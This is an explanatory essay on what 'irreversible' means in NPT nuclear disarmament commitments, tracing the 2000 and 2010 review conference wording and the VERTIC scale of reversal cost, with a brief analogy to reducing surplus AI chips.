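# What "irreversible" means in nuclear disarmament commitments, and what it would mean for surplus AI chips

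## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and what a nuclear arsenal consists of

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the main international agreement on which states may have nuclear weapons and what obligations those states have to the others. It dates from July 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The parties agreed in 2000, and again in 2010, that nuclear disarmament should be irreversible, but they have never agreed on what the word means. It is easier to see why after learning what the treaty requires, how its parties reach agreements, and what a state must physically eliminate to disarm.

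### The bargain and Article VI

The treaty recognises two classes of state. Nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. North Korea also has them, and its status under the treaty is unclear.

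The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out the exchange. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify this (Article III). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give weapons to anyone or help others build them (Article I). All parties keep the right to civilian nuclear energy (Article IV) and accept the disarmament duty in Article VI. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this "grand bargain" as other states going without nuclear forces if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament.

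Under Article VI, which is one sentence long, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament. Each party also undertakes to pursue negotiations on a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would include conventional forces, under strict international control.

On its face, Article VI imposes a duty to negotiate. It sets no deadline or number of warheads and does not provide for inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states, and the word "irreversible" appears nowhere in the treaty. The preamble is more concrete about the goal, mentioning an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, the liquidation of stockpiles, and the removal of weapons and their means of delivery from national arsenals. But a preamble states aims, and this one leaves the removal to the future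 treaty on general and complete disarmament that Article VI also mentions. Lawyers still argue over how much Article VI requires. *The Meaning of Article VI*, a study of the clause under the rules of treaty interpretation, starts from the premise that the exact scope of its rights and obligations is uncertain.

Inspectors can check whether a non-nuclear-weapon state is keeping its promise, but there is no agreed test for whether a nuclear-weapon state is keeping its own. According to the European Leadership Network (2021), the treaty's review process came from this imbalance. Article VI set no time limit, and the technologically advanced non-nuclear states of the late 1960s wanted a regular occasion to ask the nuclear-weapon states about their progress.

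### How a review conference reaches agreement

That occasion is the review conference, normally held every five years. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2023), describes the routine. A conference lasts four weeks and opens with several days of speeches. Three main committees then meet for about two weeks, one on disarmament, one on non-proliferation and regional questions, and one on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, while their chairs circulate draft reports. The conference president is supposed to combine the agreed reports, but no main committee has adopted a substantive report since 2000. The president therefore writes a combined draft, negotiates it in the last week, often with a small group of influential delegations, and puts it to the full conference on the final day.

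The final document passes by consensus, which means that no state objects to it, although the rules allow a vote. Under the draft rules of procedure for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), delegates must first exhaust every effort at consensus. If a matter of substance still comes to a vote, the president delays the vote for 48 hours. Approval then requires two thirds of those voting, a majority that must also include at least half of the participating states, plus one. Hartwell and Spilman (2026) point out in *The False Binary* that every conference has nevertheless sought its final document by consensus. The reason is probably that a text on what the five nuclear-weapon states must do with their arsenals would have little effect if the five had voted against it.

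Review conferences have rarely reached consensus, and the strength of that consensus has varied. The table below draws on Hartwell and Spilman, on *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and, for the last three conferences, on Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

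| Conference | Consensus on substance? | Qualification or main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Delegations attached reservations and their own interpretations |
| 1980 | No | Lack of progress on disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | The text recorded open disagreement over a nuclear test ban |
| 1990 | No | The test ban again |
| 1995 | In part | Parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted disarmament principles, but no final document |
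| 2000 | Yes | The only full consensus, on both the review of the past and steps for the future |
| 2005 | No | The United States would not treat the steps of 2000 as the baseline |
| 2010 | In part | Consensus on an action plan; the president issued the review of the past on his own authority |
| 2015 | No | The United States rejected a proposal for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
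| 2022 | No | Russia rejected references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupies at Zaporizhzhia |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over language on Iran |

In 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward. He told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus, so no single state had blocked it. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegation insisted on a line barring Iran from ever seeking nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning attacks on its nuclear facilities. Disarmament was also in dispute, and the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to strip specific commitments from the drafts, but the last three conferences failed mostly because of disputes about regions and wars. The 2010 document therefore remains the parties' most recent agreed statement on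 irreversibility. The next conference is due in 2031.

Parties to the NPT disagree about how far the language agreed at its review conferences binds them. Stoiber (2003), in *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000*, records Cuba's view that certain language in the 2000 document was binding on all parties, and the American reply that the United States did not consider itself bound by every statement in it. Stoiber takes a position between the two. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets interpreters take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, so a consensus document has at least some legal effect, as an agreed definition of "irreversible" would have had.

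The one conference with a full consensus was unlikely to provide definitions, though. In *An Unequivocal Success?*, written within weeks of the conference, Rauf (2000) judged that the delegates had concealed deep differences and that the wording was ambiguous enough for all sides to claim victory.

### The layers of an arsenal

A nuclear arsenal is a stack of things that a state can give up one at a time and, in many cases, get back.

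A nuclear arsenal includes delivery vehicles, the missiles or aircraft that carry weapons to their targets. The warhead is the complete explosive device that the vehicle carries, including its casing and electronics. Inside the warhead is the pit, a core of fissile material that ordinary explosives squeeze until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and pits are usually made of plutonium. The arsenal also includes the facilities that enrich uranium or produce plutonium, the factories that shape pits and assemble warheads, and the skilled people who design, build, maintain and handle all of it.

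Much of the world's nuclear stockpile is already neither ready to fire nor dismantled. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which only 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft. The other two thirds were off their delivery vehicles. By subtraction, some 5,700 of these were in storage but available to the military, and about 2,400, almost all of them Russian or American, had left military service and were awaiting dismantlement. Keeping warheads off their delivery vehicles should not be counted as disarmament, because China normally keeps its arsenal this way, with the vast majority of its roughly 620 warheads stored away from their launchers.

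States sometimes restore layers they have given up. Britain's air force lost its nuclear role in 1998. In 2025 the government announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs, and Kristensen and Korda expect the role to return from the early 2030s, more than thirty years after it ended. Britain can restore the role quickly, perhaps within a decade of the decision, because an ally already has the aircraft and the bombs. The United States could expand its deployed force faster. SIPRI notes that it could load more warheads onto its existing launchers and reactivate empty ones.

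SIPRI estimates that North Korea has perhaps 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more, so a count of warheads alone would miss a third of what it could field. Weapons plants and the people who run them are harder to count and take a long time to build up. Britain has had warheads continuously since it first built them and has a working weapons establishment, yet Kristensen and Korda think its next warhead is unlikely to enter service before the late 2030s or early 2040s. A new design takes longer than a copy of an old one, so this timeline doesn't show how fast a disarmed state could rearm, but it does suggest that organisations make up much of an arsenal.

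### One warhead, four meanings of "irreversible"

Suppose a crew removes a warhead from a missile and stores it in a guarded bunker on the same base, leaving the missile in its silo. The government announces, truthfully, that it has one fewer warhead deployed. If it changes its mind, the crew can put the warhead back. The reversal time is the time between deciding to undo a step and regaining the lost capability, and in this case it is very short.

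Most specialists now treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, meaning how hard, slow, costly and visible it would be to undo a step. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, give the usual reason for not demanding more: in purely technical terms, fully irreversible disarmament is impossible, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons. The word entered arms control through talks between Washington and Moscow. Mayhew and Sokov (2025), in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, recount that negotiators wanted to make sure that reductions would not later be undone, and turned to technical, legal, political and normative measures. Organisations and skills should have their own category, and norms can be counted as political, which leaves four meanings to apply to the warhead in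 the bunker: technical, legal, political and organisational.

Physical irreversibility means that an object or material has been changed so much that restoring it is impossible or very costly. Moving a warhead does not change it physically. Dismantlement, which is taking the warhead apart, achieves some irreversibility, but the plutonium pit survives intact and can go into another warhead. Only disposition makes the step physically hard to undo. In disposition, the state converts the plutonium into a form that is hard to use in weapons, or buries it. Even then, if the state keeps a spare warhead of the same type nearby, a reserve that specialists call a hedge, it can rearm the missile the same day.

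Legal irreversibility means that a binding rule forbids the state from putting the warhead back or replacing it with another, and gives the state no lawful way out. Few arms treaties come close. A party may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, so its limits ended without either country having to withdraw or break the treaty.

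A disarmament step is institutionally irreversible when the organisations, skilled staff, budgets and supply chains needed to undo it no longer exist. For a warhead, that means the crew has disbanded, the maintenance workshop has closed, and no supplier makes the parts that wear out. The warhead then slowly becomes unusable, and the state would have to recruit and train people before it could do much about that. A state that keeps other missiles on duty also keeps their crews, so this can hardly happen to a single warhead. It requires the state to give up a whole class of weapon or its whole arsenal.

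Political irreversibility leaves the warheads intact in storage, but governments and publics no longer want to put them back on missiles, or the political opposition to doing so would be too strong. This can be the strongest barrier of the four while it lasts, because a state that does not want a weapon will not try to get it back. But it may not last. In 1992 the United States pledged not to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy, and Kristensen and Korda report that it is now developing one.

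Advanced AI chips raise the same question. A state that agreed to operate fewer of them would have to switch off the surplus, and stored chips can be returned to service, much as stored warheads can. Whether the reduction lasted would depend on what happened to the chips, what rules covered them, what factories and engineers were available to replace them, and whether the state wanted to use them again.

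## What the 2000 and 2010 commitments say

When the NPT's parties agreed in 2000 that disarmament should be irreversible, American and Russian officials had been using the word with each other for at least six years. By 1994 the two governments had a joint working group on nuclear safeguards, transparency and irreversibility. In a joint statement that year (Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, 1994), they told the group to find measures by March 1995 that would "increase the transparency and irreversibility" of nuclear reductions. They probably saw irreversibility as a matter of degree rather than an absolute bar, since they spoke of increasing it. They also agreed to exchange detailed figures on their total stocks of warheads and fissile material, presumably because neither could judge how fast the other might rebuild without knowing what it had kept.

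### From American–Russian talks to the treaty

On 10 May 1995, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin issued the *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility of the Process of Reducing Nuclear Weapons* (Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, 1995). They declared that fissile material from eliminated weapons, once surplus to their security needs, would not go into new weapons. They also planned for each country to monitor the other's stores of this material. The NPT's parties were then meeting in New York to decide how long the treaty should last. In the companion *Joint Statement on Nonproliferation* (1995), the presidents urged them to make it permanent, and the parties did so the next day. Clinton and Yeltsin presumably had these parties in mind when they spoke of making their own cuts last.

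At Helsinki in March 1997, the two presidents extended the idea from material to warheads. According to Atomwaffen A-Z's *1997 joint parameters on reductions* (1997), they agreed to negotiate START III, a treaty that would limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 long-range warheads by the end of 2007. It was to include openness about warhead inventories, the destruction of warheads, and other "technical and organizational measures" to make deep cuts irreversible and prevent a rapid increase in the number of warheads. This was more ambitious than earlier treaties, which Mayhew and Sokov say concentrated on missiles and other delivery vehicles because it was easier to devise rules for counting them. The presidents promised less on fissile material. An American account of the summit, in the documents of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, describes a commitment only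 to consider "issues related to transparency in nuclear materials". The two countries never concluded START III.

In these statements, irreversibility meant roughly that neither country could quickly rebuild what it had cut. The main measures were physical, and monitoring would show the other side that they had worked. Mayhew and colleagues note that the word also came up at the 1995 NPT conference, in connection with arms control. But it first appeared in a consensus final document in 2000, according to *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2021), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom. By then the word had lost most of the detail the Americans and Russians had given it.

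### How the parties arrived at the 2000 wording

The proposal came from the New Agenda Coalition, seven states (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden) that wanted faster progress on disarmament. They submitted a draft on 24 April 2000, the day the conference opened. *The Review Conference Opens* (Johnson and Rissanen, 2000) reprints it. Under the draft, the five nuclear-weapon states would "undertake" to apply the principle to "all nuclear disarmament, nuclear arms reduction, and nuclear arms control measures". They would also widen the Trilateral Initiative, a project in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were working out how inspectors could verify surplus weapons material. All five would join similar arrangements "to ensure the irreversible removal of fissile material from weapons programmes".

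Only some of the other delegations used the word. The European Union said two days later that the American and Russian declarations on "transparency and irreversibility with regard to fissile materials" had encouraged it, which ties the treaty debate directly to the talks of the 1990s. The Non-Aligned Movement, a much larger group of mostly developing states, did not use the word in its 47 draft recommendations. The joint statement that the five nuclear-weapon states issued on 1 May also omits it, though it commits them to placing surplus fissile material under international verification "as soon as practicable".

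Clive Pearson, a New Zealand diplomat, chaired the group working on practical disarmament steps. His draft of 11 May, reproduced in the 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Report of Main Committee I* (2000), refers to irreversibility in three places. One item has the principle "being applied to all nuclear disarmament and nuclear arms control measures". Another would place surplus fissile material under international safeguards "to ensure the irreversibility of nuclear disarmament". A third would have states reduce non-strategic nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons that no treaty limited by number, "in a transparent and irreversible manner leading to their total elimination". Pearson kept the New Agenda's principle, but his draft no longer has the five states undertaking to apply it.

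The conference was close to deadlock by then, and the five nuclear-weapon states and the seven New Agenda states worked out the final wording in private talks moderated by a Norwegian diplomat. Johnson (2000), in *The 2000 NPT Review Conference*, gives the fullest account. By 17 May the twelve had "watered down and substantially agreed" several paragraphs, including the one on irreversibility. She attributes this to the group as a whole and does not identify any state as objecting to the word "irreversibility".

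She is more specific about the four issues that had stalled the talks. France and Russia resisted an unequivocal undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals. Russia did not want to discuss non-strategic weapons except in the context of strategic stability. China wanted to delete the language on transparency, or to match it with a pledge by all five not to use nuclear weapons first. France disliked the wording that would bring all five states into the disarmament process. Irreversibility was not on this list, so the five had apparently found a version of it they could accept. Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, who spoke for the New Agenda states, told other delegations on 18 May that the package as a whole was too weak and he did not much like it, but it offered a practical way forward.

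The text adopted in the 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000) differs from Pearson's draft in all three places. The general item omits the word "all". The item on non-strategic weapons omits both "irreversible" and "total elimination", and bases reductions on "unilateral initiatives". That change fits Russia's known objection, although Johnson does not make the connection.

The item on fissile material is harder to judge. It became step 10, under which the five are to arrange the verification and disposal of surplus material so that it "remains permanently outside military programmes". Its phrases "as soon as practicable" and "other relevant international verification" come from the five's own statement of 1 May, and the second is looser than Pearson's "safeguards". But "permanently" is a strong word, and it applies to something inspectors could check. The drafters traded a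 broad claim about disarmament as a whole for a more exact one about material.

### Reading step 5

Step 5 of the Thirteen Practical Steps is a single phrase. In it, the parties agreed to apply "the principle of irreversibility" to "nuclear disarmament" and to "nuclear and other related arms control and reduction measures".

Step 5 does not specify who must act, although the drafters did so elsewhere in the list. The undertaking to eliminate arsenals in step 6 is "by the nuclear-weapon States", and the regular reports in step 12 are "by all States parties". The wording of step 5 supports two readings. A non-nuclear-weapon state could reasonably argue that it must be intended for the five nuclear-weapon states, since they are the only parties the treaty recognises as having arsenals to reduce. One of the five could answer that the steps are meant to implement Article VI, which binds every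 party.

The principle has a wide scope. "Nuclear disarmament" could mean the whole process or its end point. The phrase "other related" extends the principle beyond nuclear weapons, perhaps to missiles or to limits on missile defence, which several delegations raised in their opening statements. But because the text does not say "all" measures, a government can maintain that the principle applies to arms control in general without governing each measure.

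The verb "apply" is weak for a different reason. A state can apply a principle by giving it some weight in a decision, even if it gives other considerations more. If states had agreed that each reduction "shall be irreversible," they could be judged on whether a given reduction was, but under Step 5 they can be judged only on whether they took irreversibility into account, and it would be difficult to show that they had not.

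Suppose a government retires a hundred warheads, dismantles them and stores the plutonium pits, then builds the pits into new warheads ten years later. Johnson (2000) wrote in *Successful Conference*, her briefing on the day the conference ended, that step 5 was important because some nuclear-weapon states tended to do something similar, recycling plutonium, highly enriched uranium and other components from dismantled weapons. On that reading, the government has broken its commitment. But nothing in step 5 refutes two replies the government could make. It could say that it presented the retirement only as maintenance of an ageing stockpile, not as disarmament. It could also say that it applied the principle by dismantling warheads it could have kept whole.

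Step 10 would cover this case only if the government had designated the plutonium as "no longer required for military purposes". Each state makes that designation for itself, so a government that wants to keep more plutonium available for military use can designate less.

The document's review of the previous five years gives some idea of what the parties had in mind. In it, they stress the importance of verifying material "that has been irreversibly transferred to peaceful purposes". They also welcome efforts to make disarmament measures irreversible, "in particular" through the verification, management and disposition of surplus fissile material. So the example of irreversibility they gave in 2000 was fissile material. It was only an example, though, and "management" is a loose term that can include keeping intact pits in a well-guarded store, from which a state could retrieve them with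 little delay.

### What the parties added in 2010

By 2010, the five nuclear-weapon states had become comfortable with the word "irreversible". In a joint statement to that year's conference, quoted by Norway and the United Kingdom, they reaffirmed a responsibility to take "concrete and credible steps towards irreversible disarmament", with provisions for verification. The parties then used the word in two items of the 64-point action plan, the part of the conference's outcome that had full consensus.

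In action 2, all of the treaty's members "commit to apply" the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency when they implement "their treaty obligations". In action 17, "all States are encouraged to support the development of appropriate legally binding verification arrangements" through the IAEA "to ensure the irreversible removal of fissile material" that a nuclear-weapon state has designated as surplus.

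| Text | Who is to act | Strength | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Agenda draft, April 2000 | The five nuclear-weapon states | "undertake" to apply | All nuclear disarmament, reduction and arms control measures |
| Pearson's draft, May 2000 | Nobody named | principle "being applied" | All nuclear disarmament and nuclear arms control measures |
| Step 5, May 2000 | Nobody named | principle "to apply" | Nuclear disarmament, and nuclear and related arms control and reductions |
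| Action 2, 2010 | All parties | "commit to apply" | Implementation of treaty obligations |
| Action 17, 2010 | All states | "are encouraged to support" | Verification of the removal of surplus fissile material |

The commitments differ most obviously in who has to act. The New Agenda states had wanted to bind five governments, step 5 bound nobody in particular, and action 2 bound every party. Norway and the United Kingdom present this as a gain in clarity, because it showed that non-nuclear-weapon states were committed as well. Action 2 did settle who was bound, but it also made the commitment less targeted, because the five had no greater duty under it than Ireland or Mexico. It is also unclear what Ireland or Mexico should do, since they have no nuclear weapons to dismantle. Perhaps they should accept permanent inspections, or not build plants that would let them make weapons quickly,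 but the parties didn't spell this out.

"Commit" is the firmest verb in any of the adopted texts that mention irreversibility. But the commitment is still to apply a principle, so a breach remains difficult to prove. The scope may even have shrunk, because step 5 covers arms control and reduction measures whatever the reason for them, while action 2 covers the implementation of treaty obligations. A government that scrapped old bombers to save money could argue that it was not implementing the treaty, so action 2 did not apply. That argument would be awkward for the five nuclear-weapon states, which present their unilateral cuts at review conferences as evidence that they comply with Article VI.

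The grouping of irreversibility with verifiability and transparency predates 2010. The Americans and Russians had paired irreversibility with transparency since at least 1994, and the European Union included both in a list of principles in 2000, alongside accountability and confidence-building. Cuba submitted a working paper to the failed 2005 conference. Its title, as listed by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes transparency, verification and irreversibility as "essential principles" of nuclear disarmament. In 2010, every party agreed to this grouping in Action 2.

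Keeping the three together has a practical purpose. Other states have little reason to rely on a state having melted down its warheads if it lets nobody check. If a state only puts its warheads in storage but inspectors monitor the site, other states will at least learn quickly if it changes its mind. The parties did not say whether more of one could make up for less of another. In the American–Russian talks, it was up to negotiators to bargain over that trade-off in each treaty.

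The review paragraphs of 2000 had already linked irreversibility to the removal of surplus fissile material, although Norway and the United Kingdom also credit the 2010 conference with making that link for the first time in a consensus document. In 2010 the parties moved the link from the review of the past into the plan for the future, and added the idea of legally binding verification. Both had been raised ten years earlier. The New Agenda draft of April 2000 contains the exact phrase "to ensure the irreversible removal of fissile material", and Johnson records that some states at the 2000 conference wanted more binding obligations than the voluntary arrangements then on offer for surplus material.

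The New Agenda states therefore recovered their phrase, but in a weaker commitment. In their draft, the five nuclear-weapon states would have undertaken to bring their own programmes under such arrangements. Under action 17, states in general "are encouraged" to support the "development" of "appropriate" arrangements, so a state that does not do so breaks no promise. Even if the arrangements came into being, each nuclear-weapon state would still choose which material to designate. Action 17 also leaves open who would pay for verifying this material. In 2000 France wanted the IAEA's regular budget to cover it, arguing that disarmament benefits everyone, while Brazil and others thought that the states with the material should pay.

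Actions 2 and 17 do not mention warheads. At Helsinki, Clinton and Yeltsin had named destroying warheads as a way to make cuts irreversible, but the NPT's parties applied the word to the material taken out of warheads, never to the warheads themselves. A state could fully satisfy the wording of action 17 and still keep thousands of complete weapons in reserve, because the material inside them would never count as surplus.

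The commitments also omit the laboratories that design weapons, although South Africa raised the issue in 2000. It proposed a paragraph calling on the nuclear-weapon states not to conduct tests, including laboratory tests, to develop and modernise their weapons, and supported it with dated quotations from four of those states during the test-ban negotiations. Britain, France, Russia and the United States rejected the paragraph and accused South Africa of quoting them out of context. South Africa was arguing about modernisation and did not mention irreversibility, but a state would also need a working design laboratory to rebuild a modern arsenal after giving one up.

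The parties set no test of success for either action. They did not specify how long a reversal must take, what form plutonium must be converted into, or which body would decide whether a step qualified. Verification and transparency have since received far more attention than irreversibility. *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025) announces a meeting that Wilton Park, a British conference organisation, held with the British and Norwegian foreign ministries. It describes irreversibility as the one principle of the three that "has remained underdeveloped".

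### The neighbouring actions on material and plants

Action 17 is one of four actions on fissile material. The other three would do at least as much to make disarmament hard to undo, though actions 15 and 18 do not use the word "irreversible". In action 15, the parties agreed that the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, should immediately start work on a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. Action 18 encourages states that have not yet done so to begin dismantling the plants that make such material or converting them to peaceful use.

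Action 16 does not use the word "irreversible" itself, but action 17 does, and it opens with a reference to action 16. Action 16 carries over much of step 10 from 2000, including the aim that surplus material should remain "permanently outside military programmes", but its opening is weaker. Step 10 consists of "arrangements by all nuclear-weapon States" to place the material under verification. Under action 16, those states "are encouraged to commit to declare, as appropriate," their surplus material to the IAEA and to place it under verification. A state could choose not to commit, or could commit and then decide that a declaration was not appropriate. On this point, the 2010 text is less demanding of the five nuclear-weapon states than the 2000 text, even though the section around it contains more about irreversibility.

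Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish two ways in which states have used "irreversible". One is the "irreversible removal" of existing weapons or material from military use, and the other is "irreversible restrictions" on the capacity to make more. Oddly, the parties to the 2010 plan used the word for removal, in action 17, but left it out of both actions on production, even though the two depend on each other. A state that gives up ten tonnes of plutonium can replace it if it keeps a reactor and a plant for extracting more, while one with a large stock can give up its plants and not need them for decades. Action 18 also allows plants to be converted instead of dismantled, and a plant converted to peaceful use keeps its buildings, some of its equipment and many of its trained staff.

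### Where the four meanings fit

None of these texts specifies whether irreversibility is physical, legal, institutional or political, but some fit one meaning better than others. Step 5 is general enough to fit all four. The surrounding paragraphs on fissile material are closest to physical irreversibility, most clearly where they cover disposition, but they also allow for storage under inspection.

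The commitment in Action 2 cannot be purely physical, because it binds more than 180 states that have no nuclear weapons, and most of them have nothing to destroy or convert. If it means anything for those states, it must concern the rules they accept, the industries they build or the policies they keep to. It could still have a physical meaning for the five nuclear-weapon states, so the same words may require different things of different parties.

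Action 17 comes closest to giving "irreversible" a definite meaning, and that meaning is legal, because the action provides for a binding verification arrangement. The "irreversible removal" it calls for could still take two very different forms. A state might turn its surplus plutonium into reactor fuel and use it, or it might leave the pits in a vault under IAEA seals. In the second case, taking the pits back would be unlawful and quickly detected, but it would take only as long as breaking the seals and driving the pits to a weapons plant.

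Institutional irreversibility has the least support. Action 18 touches on it by covering production plants, and in 2000 the parties welcomed the "close-down and dismantling of nuclear weapon-related facilities" without calling it irreversible. No step or action requires a state to disband a design team or end a supply contract. Step 9 comes closest to political irreversibility. It calls for the five nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons "a diminishing role" in their security policies to make elimination easier, but a government can reverse such a policy with a new strategy paper.

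In a working paper to the next preparatory meeting, the New Agenda Coalition (2002) called the commitments of 1995 and 2000 binding on all parties and added, "There can be no going back." Even if the commitments are legally binding, they leave open how much irreversibility the parties promised. The word "principle" in step 5 and action 2 suggests that irreversibility is a matter of degree. The parties came closest to an absolute bar in step 10 and action 16, which aim to keep material out of military programmes "permanently".

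## Irreversibility as an absolute bar or as a cost of reversal

*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) is a study written for the Swiss foreign ministry at VERTIC, a London organisation that works on how to verify treaties. For the ordinary meaning of "irreversible", it quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, where the word describes something that "cannot be undone, repealed, or annulled". If the NPT's parties meant the word in this sense in 2000 and 2010, they promised something no state can deliver.

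### Why nothing meets the dictionary standard

The obstacle to absolute irreversibility is knowledge, which outlasts plutonium pits and production plants. A state can burn its blueprints, but no inspector could establish that it had kept no copies, and its physicists and engineers would still remember how the weapons worked. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford (2024), a former senior American nonproliferation official, calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction". He argues that a state that has built a bomb from scratch can do it again, and more easily, because everyone now knows that it is possible. A 2022 report from Wilton Park had suggested that disarmament could become irreversible only if the world eliminated all fissile material and abandoned nuclear fission. Ford thinks even those steps would not be enough.

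Some of the knowledge does fade. Cliff and colleagues cite the nuclear policy specialists James Acton and George Perkovich, who point out that machinists learn to shape weapon parts on the job, not from manuals. If a generation of them died without training successors, the state would have to work out the skill again. This would slow rearmament but not rule it out, because the state would be in the same position as any other country starting from nothing, and several countries have built nuclear weapons from that position, including North Korea with very limited resources.

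Ford concludes that insisting on irreversibility is confusing at best, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Cliff and colleagues keep the term but use it to describe how difficult disarmament would be to reverse.

### A scale of cost and difficulty

The idea of treating irreversibility as a cost of reversal is borrowed from the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argued that people should ask what it would cost to reverse environmental or health damage, rather than whether they could. Applied to disarmament, irreversibility becomes a matter of how costly and difficult it would be for a state to rearm. Disarmament measures then range from those a government could undo with a simple decision to those that would take a huge national effort to undo.

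Cliff and colleagues describe five levels on this scale, each adding to the one before. All five assume that the state has dismantled all its warheads, because the study is about keeping a disarmed state disarmed. The plants that matter most are enrichment plants, which can make highly enriched uranium, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

| Level | What the state does | What it would then have to do to rearm |
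|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantles all warheads and stops making fissile material for weapons | Put its stored pits back into warheads |
| 2 | Destroys the pits | Make new pits from its remaining material |
| 3 | Destroys all its highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and accepts inspection of all nuclear facilities | Make new material, in plants under inspection or in secret ones |
| 4 | Eliminates its enrichment and reprocessing plants | Rebuild at least one such plant first |
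| 5 | Eliminates every nuclear facility, including power reactors | Rebuild a nuclear industry, from mining onwards |

The study then applies these levels to three invented countries.

Country A is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, with 129 warheads, strong industry and two enrichment plants, one military and one civilian. Its case shows how much a civilian industry can help a state rearm. If A shuts the military plant at Level 1, it can still make weapon-grade uranium in the civilian plant by running the same process for longer. Even at Level 5, Cliff and colleagues expect A would probably need no more than a decade to rearm. They infer this rough figure from how long the existing nuclear-weapon states took to build their first weapons.

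Country B is a developing country that never joined the NPT. It has 76 warheads, all of which use plutonium, one reprocessing plant and no enrichment plant. Level 1 would do little to slow its rearmament. Even if B disabled its production plants so thoroughly that restarting them took a year, it would still have 76 pits ready to go back into weapons. Level 4 would hinder B much more. To rearm, it would have to rebuild its only reprocessing plant or import precision equipment for enrichment, and it is more exposed to sanctions than A. It would also have to give up its civilian plan to make fuel for new power reactors.

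Country C is an NPT member that broke its promise and secretly built ten bombs with uranium from a hidden enrichment plant. Other states therefore cannot be sure that there is no eleventh bomb or second plant, so C could reach Level 4 on paper and still be able to rearm at once. If it has hidden nothing else, the study suggests it might need a decade or more to rearm from Level 5.

The same step can therefore be worth a great deal in one country and almost nothing in another, because its value depends on everything the state has left. Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023) develop this point in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*. A state can easily take back enriched uranium stored under seal on its own territory. But if it has also dismantled its enrichment plants and the workshops that turn uranium into metal, it must undo several measures, which gives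 other states more chances to notice.

A weakness of the VERTIC scale is that it ranks levels of irreversibility but includes few estimates of how long reversal would take. Cliff and colleagues estimate that a state could return stored warheads to their missiles within hours or days, and that reversing Level 5 would take about a decade. They give no estimates for the levels in between, where any realistic agreement would probably fall.

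### Whether a matter of degree can be a standard

If irreversibility is a matter of degree, every disarmament step is at least slightly irreversible. A crew needs a few hours to bring a warhead back from a bunker, so a government could call storing it there somewhat irreversible and say that it had applied the principle. Ford sees this as a fault in the word itself. He thinks it is sensible to ask how hard, slow and expensive rearmament would be, but "irreversible" seems to him to describe something a step either is or isn't. A government could therefore make reversal slightly harder and take credit for making it impossible.

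States use the word "irreversible" loosely. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, France told the 2015 review conference that it meant to completely and irreversibly dismantle the plants that had made its weapons material, at a total cost of €6 billion. "Irreversibly" is a fair description of the dismantling, since France would have to build the plants again. But France kept its arsenal, and on the VERTIC scale, closing production plants adds little irreversibility while a state already has enough material.

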